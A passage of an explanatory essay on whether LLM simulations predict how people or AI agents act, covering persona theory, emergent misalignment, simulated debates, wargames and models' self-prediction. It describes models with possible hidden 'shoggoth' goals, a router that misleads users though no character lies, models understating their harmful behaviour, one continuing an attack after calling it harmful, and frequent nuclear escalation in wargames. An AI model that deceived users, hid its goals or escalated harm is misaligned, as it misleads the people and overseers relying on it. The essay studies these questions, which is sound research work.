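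All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to remove. Bad examples had a lasting effect only when the researchers added them late in training. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that more descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, which is true of the late additions but not of the main experiment.

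The stories about good AIs also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. A model's good initial character can apparently still change when later training includes bad examples.

These results are stronger evidence that training text shapes how AI systems act than that AI systems act as people do. The artificial documents were about AI systems, and removing the ordinary text about AI also changed the answers. If the shop wants to predict how its agent will react to an order to hide a recall, training text about AI systems under orders may matter as much as text about shop assistants.

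### Agency outside the character

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, can produce behaviour that appears in no human text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random settings, without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues cite this example and conclude that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a character. They give two reasons why current assistants may still rely mostly on characters. Post-training may teach a model little that is new, and adapting a skill the model already has is easier than learning one from scratch. They think models may learn more new things as developers scale up post-training, but are unsure whether models would then rely less on characters they already know.

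They describe a range of views about what else might be at work:

- In the view they call the "operating system", the model only runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to the characters in it.
- In the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character answers, and that mechanism can serve a goal of its own.
- In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that suits them.

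The router matters for predicting how a system will behave. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies. Or the router could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. No character lies in the second case, yet the system as a whole misleads the user. An evaluator who had studied the Assistant's honesty, however carefully, would not have predicted this.

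Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than select which character a model plays. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that set it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model then completed the message, writing as the user rather than as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, the model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training was typically close to 50%. A purely neutral simulator wouldn't do this, though the Assistant's preferences may simply have influenced what the model wrote for the user.

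*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* also reports that post-trained models, unlike pretrained ones, can recognise when they are producing a text themselves, an ability that a character in a novel lacks. Studies of models' internal features point the other way. One found that under 1% of the features were specific to post-trained models. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which view is right.

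### What would count against the theory?

AI assistants often do things that no person would. They have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that "3 + 5 = 8" was incorrect, then corrected itself in the next line. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the underlying model's limited abilities, much as a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it.

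This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour counts as a lapse in the imitation, the theory makes both outcomes about equally likely, and neither is much evidence about whether it is true. The explanation of emergent misalignment also came after the discovery. If the models trained on insecure code had merely become sloppy, the theory could have explained that too, as imitation of a careless programmer.

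Marks and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that they predict human-like intentions, not human-like competence. They also make some predictions that researchers could check in advance. Suppose the shop wants its agent to keep its internal refund limits confidential. The supplier could train it to tell customers either that it doesn't know the limits or that it can't discuss them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the agent to give it will make the agent more willing to lie about other things. The supplier could train one copy each way and compare what they tell customers about delivery dates. If the copies were equally honest about those dates, the theory would have failed a fair test.

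The theory also affects the objection that a model in a staged scenario is only playing a role. If the theory is right, the model is playing a role with real customers too, and the evaluator needs to know whether it plays the same role in both settings.

### How small differences grow

Even an almost perfect imitator can end up acting very differently from the people it imitates. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a program that learns a task by copying an expert one step at a time. They proved that if the program has an average error rate of ε in the situations the expert gets into, its expected number of bad steps over a task of T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

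Suppose the error rate is 0.001 and the task has 50 steps. If the program recovers from each error immediately, the expected cost is:

50 × 0.001 = 0.05

If one error leads it into situations the expert never met, it may go on making errors until the end. The bound is then:

50² × 0.001 = 2.5

The expected number of spoiled steps reaches this bound if all the risk of error falls on the first step. An average risk of 0.001 over 50 steps then means a 5% chance of error at the first step. An error there spoils all 50 steps, so the expected number is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If the risk is spread evenly, later errors spoil fewer steps and the expected number is about 1.25, which is still 25 times the number with immediate recovery.

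The shop's agent could have this problem if it had learned only from transcripts of good clerks. Good clerks seldom open the wrong customer's order, so the transcripts contain few examples of how to correct that mistake. An LLM's own earlier words also become part of the text it has to continue. Marks and colleagues note that once a reply has begun by agreeing to a harmful request, the most likely continuation is to keep helping. Similarly, a reply that starts curtly may continue curtly, though the training text also contains people who snap at someone and then apologise.

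Developers can reduce the problem by training a model on situations that its own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning does this because it scores the model on its own actions. But it can also teach behaviour that appears in no human text, so an agent that recovers better from its mistakes may be harder to predict from how people behave. An evaluator who compares people and models only one answer at a time may find small differences and miss much larger ones in long tasks.

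### People and models facing the same dilemmas

The most direct test is to give people and models the same choice. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four LLMs, including GPT-4, whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Like people, the models broadly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be much stronger than people's. Suppose 60% of a shop's staff would refund a customer who misses the refund deadline by one day, and a model would do so 95% of the time. The model would make the same choice as most of the staff, but a shop that expected it to act like them would badly underestimate its refunds.

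*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several LLMs with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models' task was either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater benefit, the models showed the omission bias often seen in people, but more strongly. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over an action that causes some harm, even when acting would be better overall.

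In a second study described in the preprint, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias in the models, along with another bias that people did not share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose the shop asks its agent whether it would tell a customer about a recall, and the agent says no 70% of the time. It also says no 70% of the time when asked whether it would keep quiet about the recall. The first wording suggests that the agent would disclose the recall in 30% of cases, and the second suggests 70%. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases on more natural dilemmas too.

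This result is evidence against simple imitation, because a faithful imitator would show omission bias only as strongly as people do and wouldn't have a preference for "no" that people lack. Either fault could come from the training text, which may contain more cautious advice than cautious action, or from post-training that rewards an assistant for declining. The comparison with people doesn't show which cause is responsible, and the shop would need to know that to guess whether the next model will have the same faults.

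The way the options are presented can distort such comparisons further. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. A model that prefers whichever option comes first could also appear to have different moral views in studies that order the options differently. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias meant to stay the same when the framing changes.

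Asking models exactly what people were asked does not solve this. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with the original wording, options and rating scales from studies of people. Sometimes a model replied that as an AI it had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told it to choose an option. This makes the answers comparable with people's, but it discards the model's first response. If the shop's agent would decline to decide in real use, its forced answer does not predict what customers will see.

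Models can still share some of people's less obvious habits. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they can do it from a distance than if they have to push someone with their own hands. *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in two old versions of GPT-3.5. These dilemmas are famous, though, so the models may just be repeating common answers from their training text.

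## Does simulated deliberation show what people or AI systems would decide?

The studies of moral dilemmas asked people and models for one answer at a time, but people often decide only after a discussion. Suppose the dozen LLMs that play our shop's customers, clerks and managers vote for a stricter returns policy. The owner might conclude that real customers would come to accept the policy, or that an AI manager would adopt it. She might also ask her support agent whether it would enforce the policy on a grieving widow, and treat its answer as a forecast. These are predictions about people, about an AI system in a job, and about the agent's own conduct, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

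### Debates that drift towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had GPT-3.5 play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with different life stories. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. Another agent was told only that it was an American, so its ratings showed the model's own leaning. The partisans drifted towards that leaning, even in debates without this agent. Republican agents who talked only to each other became more moderate. In an experiment in England, by contrast, real Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised when they discussed policy with their own side.

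The researchers then deliberately changed the leaning by training Mistral 7B, a small LLM, on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican. When they repeated the debates with the same characters, every participant, including the Democrat, moved towards the Republican view on climate change. The shop could therefore get a different vote on its returns policy just by using a different LLM.

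*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with a real panel. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. They answered a survey at the start, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion. The researchers built 498 agents from records of real respondents to the first survey, giving each agent one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in groups of six. In a control version, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions.

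The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. It includes three of the six LLMs.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After the same rounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| LLM with the lowest support | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |

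With all six LLMs, a majority of agents ended up in favour of halting construction, while the panel favoured resuming it. The agents' discussions had little effect on this result, since the final percentages with and without discussion differed by at most nine points. The researchers then gave each agent an argument against its current view and varied the supposed source. When agents were told the argument came from their own previous turn, 81% to 93% of them switched sides. With every LLM, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

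When asked directly, all six LLMs correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, but their agents still ended up against resuming it. Giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any LLM more than two points closer to the panel.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the real session had experts, moderators and three days of discussion. The study also covers only one poll, in which overall opinion hardly moved. A forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right, but it might have failed badly with a panel whose opinions shifted. The study therefore can't show how well the agents would follow a large change in real opinion.

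Reading the transcripts would not have exposed the problem. In separate debates about Korean environmental and family policy, the agents replied to one another more as the rounds went on, and LLM judges found them respectful. But debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on almost every measure of quality as those in which one did. Adding a line to an agent's instructions that repeated its starting position also made it much less likely to change sides. A shop's simulated customers will therefore probably seem stubborn or open to persuasion depending on whether their instructions include such a line.

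There is even less evidence about juries, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of simulated and real juries on the same cases. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) compares its simulated juries with the one in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven. Most reached no verdict. The dissenting juror was recognisable in every run, but he did not persuade the others to change their votes. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors reproduced some findings of legal psychology, such as that early impressions are hard to change, but it leaves out the jury's discussion.

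Legal researchers have also compared how well simulated and real participants perform their roles. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), the simulated prosecutor's questioning was rated better than the human's in only 40% of cases. Such ratings can help in training law students, but they don't show whether the simulated court would reach the same verdict as a real one. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for "generative juries", citing studies in which groups of LLMs behaved somewhat like groups of people. The Korean results suggest that this resemblance is not enough, because agents can appear to deliberate without influencing one another much.

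### Do many different agents cancel out the bias?

One reply is to use more agents and make them more varied, so that their errors cancel out. This works for errors that differ from agent to agent but not for an error they all share. If b is the shared error, σ the standard deviation of the individual errors and n the number of independent agents, the expected squared error of their average is:

b² + σ² / n

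Suppose 40% of the shop's customers would accept the stricter policy, but each simulated customer has a 55% chance of accepting it. The shared error is 15 percentage points. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no vote is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 50 points.

| Simulated customers | Typical random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 points | 20.8 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 15.8 points |
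| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 15.0 points |

With 10,000 simulated customers, the shop would be very confident in a majority that doesn't exist.

Using several LLMs helps if their errors differ. To check this, we averaged the six LLMs' results for the Korean panel. At the start, average support for resuming construction was 54.8%, only 2.2 points below the real figure. The individual LLMs were wrong by about 17 points on average, but some were too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. After the debates, the average was 41.5%, 17.7 points below the real figure. All six LLMs were now too low, so averaging them was no better than picking one at random. With only six LLMs, the close match at the start may have been luck, but the later result shows that LLMs from different companies can share an error.

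More varied descriptions of the agents may not produce varied opinions either. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol personas with full life stories and asked for their first and second choices on policy questions. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

The shop could measure the shared error with a human sample, as in statistical calibration, but this is expensive for deliberation. People in a discussion influence one another, so a panel of twelve gives one independent result rather than twelve. The shop would need to convene many real panels to estimate how much simulated panels differ from real ones.

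### Wargames with experts and with models

Military planners use wargames to explore how leaders might act in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams to play a wargame. The teams advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams in the same game.

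GPT-3.5 matched the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not closer to people. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed some real differences. The LLMs also differed from the experts in ways that mattered for escalation. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets.

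The simulated experts rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. These simulations therefore could not have shown a planner how a more hawkish cabinet would act, even where the average choices were right.

However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion between the players than when they stated the team's decision directly. This makes it harder to predict how an AI adviser would act from such a game. The researchers told the LLMs to imitate human teams, while a real AI adviser would probably answer as itself and might not write an imaginary meeting first.

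A later study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer LLMs with groups of students in four crisis exercises from American MBA courses, on subjects including Taiwan and the Arctic. The LLMs and the students read the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions. The LLMs picked the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time. Most of the agreement in the second round could have been chance.

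Only one group of students seems to have played each country or organisation, so we don't know how often two groups would have agreed. The students also weren't experts. The study does suggest that a good match on an opening decision may be weak evidence of a match on later ones, which matters because real crises have many rounds.

In other wargames, LLMs play the leaders, with no human players for comparison. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another. According to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to imitate accidents, so the models didn't choose every escalation. Because no people played the same game, we also can't tell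 from the 95% figure whether they would have been more restrained.

Payne's results also changed sharply with the rules, so an evaluator who tested only one kind of game would have badly misjudged both Claude and GPT-5.2. In games against other models, Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

Other studies found much more restraint. The eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, although they threatened to far more often. Their answers often changed between runs, and a model's tendency to escalate in a crisis often didn't carry over to arms control. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation because of Payne's and earlier results, but their AI players avoided war. League and Dawson then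 raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons.

These studies used different models, rules and lists of actions, so their results don't really contradict one another. They suggest that a rate of nuclear use is specific to the model and game in which it was measured. To predict how an AI system would behave as an adviser, an evaluator would have to reproduce the system's intended job, including what information it receives, whether it recommends or decides, and who reviews its advice.

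An LLM can also play the enemy for human participants. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University, defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia. Afterwards, the attachés and outside experts on Russia judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. If they found it plausible, the AI would be a reasonable training partner, but Russia could still act differently.

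### Asking a model what it would do

The shop can ask its own agent about a hypothetical case without running a wargame. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to LLMs. If the two usually matched, a developer could replace some expensive tests with questions.

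In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using twelve models and model settings and nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and checked whether its predictions were higher for the subjects in which it gave in more often.

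| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
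| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The models made better predictions when they saw the test questions, but asking a model about itself produced no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about them.

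A correlation can be low even when the predicted rates are close to the true ones. A model that answers "0%" for every subject scores zero, even if its true rates are all between 1% and 3%. But the predicted rates were often wrong too, and models tended to understate their harmful behaviour. They gave rates for harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The shop would therefore do better to ask its agent what "a capable AI agent" would do about a recall, although the answer still wouldn't be specific to its own agent.

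Other models' behaviour isn't always a good guide either. It predicted well which questions a model would find difficult, because models mostly struggle with the same subjects. But in a test of whether customer-service agents follow company policy, an agent's behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with other models' behaviour and only 0.01 with the models' own predictions from a description. The shop has to test its agent directly for this kind of behaviour.

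Developers can train a model to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

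Some studies find a closer match between what models report and what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's belief about a case from its answers about probabilities, then uses that belief to predict its decisions. This method worked better for more capable models.

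These results are compatible with the poor self-predictions. If a model rates poetry above bookkeeping, it only has to choose poetry for the rating to match its behaviour. To predict how often it will give in to an annoyed user, it needs information about its behaviour across many conversations, none of which it can remember. Shared preferences could also explain some of the agreement between ratings and choices. If nearly all models prefer poetry, a model's rating may predict its choice without revealing anything specific to that model.

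Even a model that perfectly predicted its own behaviour in tests might not predict how it behaves with real users. Blandfort and Pawar compared what models said with what they did in tests, and acknowledge that they couldn't detect whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 continued an attack after calling it harmful, and what the shop's agent says about a recall may likewise not match what it does.

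### When the simulation defines the answer

A simulation can also define a judgement instead of forecasting one. In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to give a powerful AI a goal without listing everything people value. The proposal starts with a mathematical model of a particular person. We imagine her in a simulated environment with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as she needs to think. At the end, she writes down what the AI should aim for, and that is its goal. The AI doesn't have to run this simulation, only to act on its best estimate of what she would write.

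In 2016 Christiano described a related scheme called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can put smaller questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as she would if she had the same machine to consult. She is consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies, and the scheme's answer is the first copy's final reply. The shop's owner could ask whether to adopt the stricter policy, and have copies of herself consider what it would save, whom it would hurt and what competitors do.

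If the conclusion of a simulated deliberation is defined as the right answer, it can't be a mistaken forecast, but it also isn't evidence about anything else, including whether the real person would accept it. A thousand simulated years of solitary thought might turn her into someone whose values she would now reject. She might also reach a different conclusion if she read the same books in another order, in which case there is no single answer to what she would think after reflection.

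We could try to test for this by changing the environment and checking whether she reaches the same conclusion. The Korean experiments show why agreement would not be enough. On six of seven policy questions, groups of agents ended with similar majorities whether they had all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly divided. But on five of the seven, real public opinion lay outside the range of those results. The agents' conclusions were stable mainly because of the LLM, not because they matched the people it was imitating. An imperfect model of a person could likewise reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

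A defender could reply that the person only has to endorse the procedure. People agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling without being able to predict it because they trust the arbitrator and the rules. The shop's owner might similarly trust a copy of herself with plenty of time more than her own hurried opinion. She could reasonably adopt such a scheme on that basis if she had good reason to trust the procedure, but the definition doesn't include one.

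Building the scheme would still require predicting a person's answers. Nobody can simulate a person perfectly, so a developer would have to use a model trained to imitate her, and each of its answers could differ from hers. Suppose the owner's question is divided into three, each of those into three, and each of those into three again, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 answers. If the model has an independent 1% chance of getting each answer wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. Some errors may not affect the final answer, and copies of the model could check one another's work.

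Checking helps much less with errors that the copies share. If the owner wrongly believes that customers never read the returns policy, all 40 copies in a perfect simulation will believe it too. They may discover the mistake if one of them reasons carefully enough or has the right facts, but averaging the answers of more copies won't remove it.
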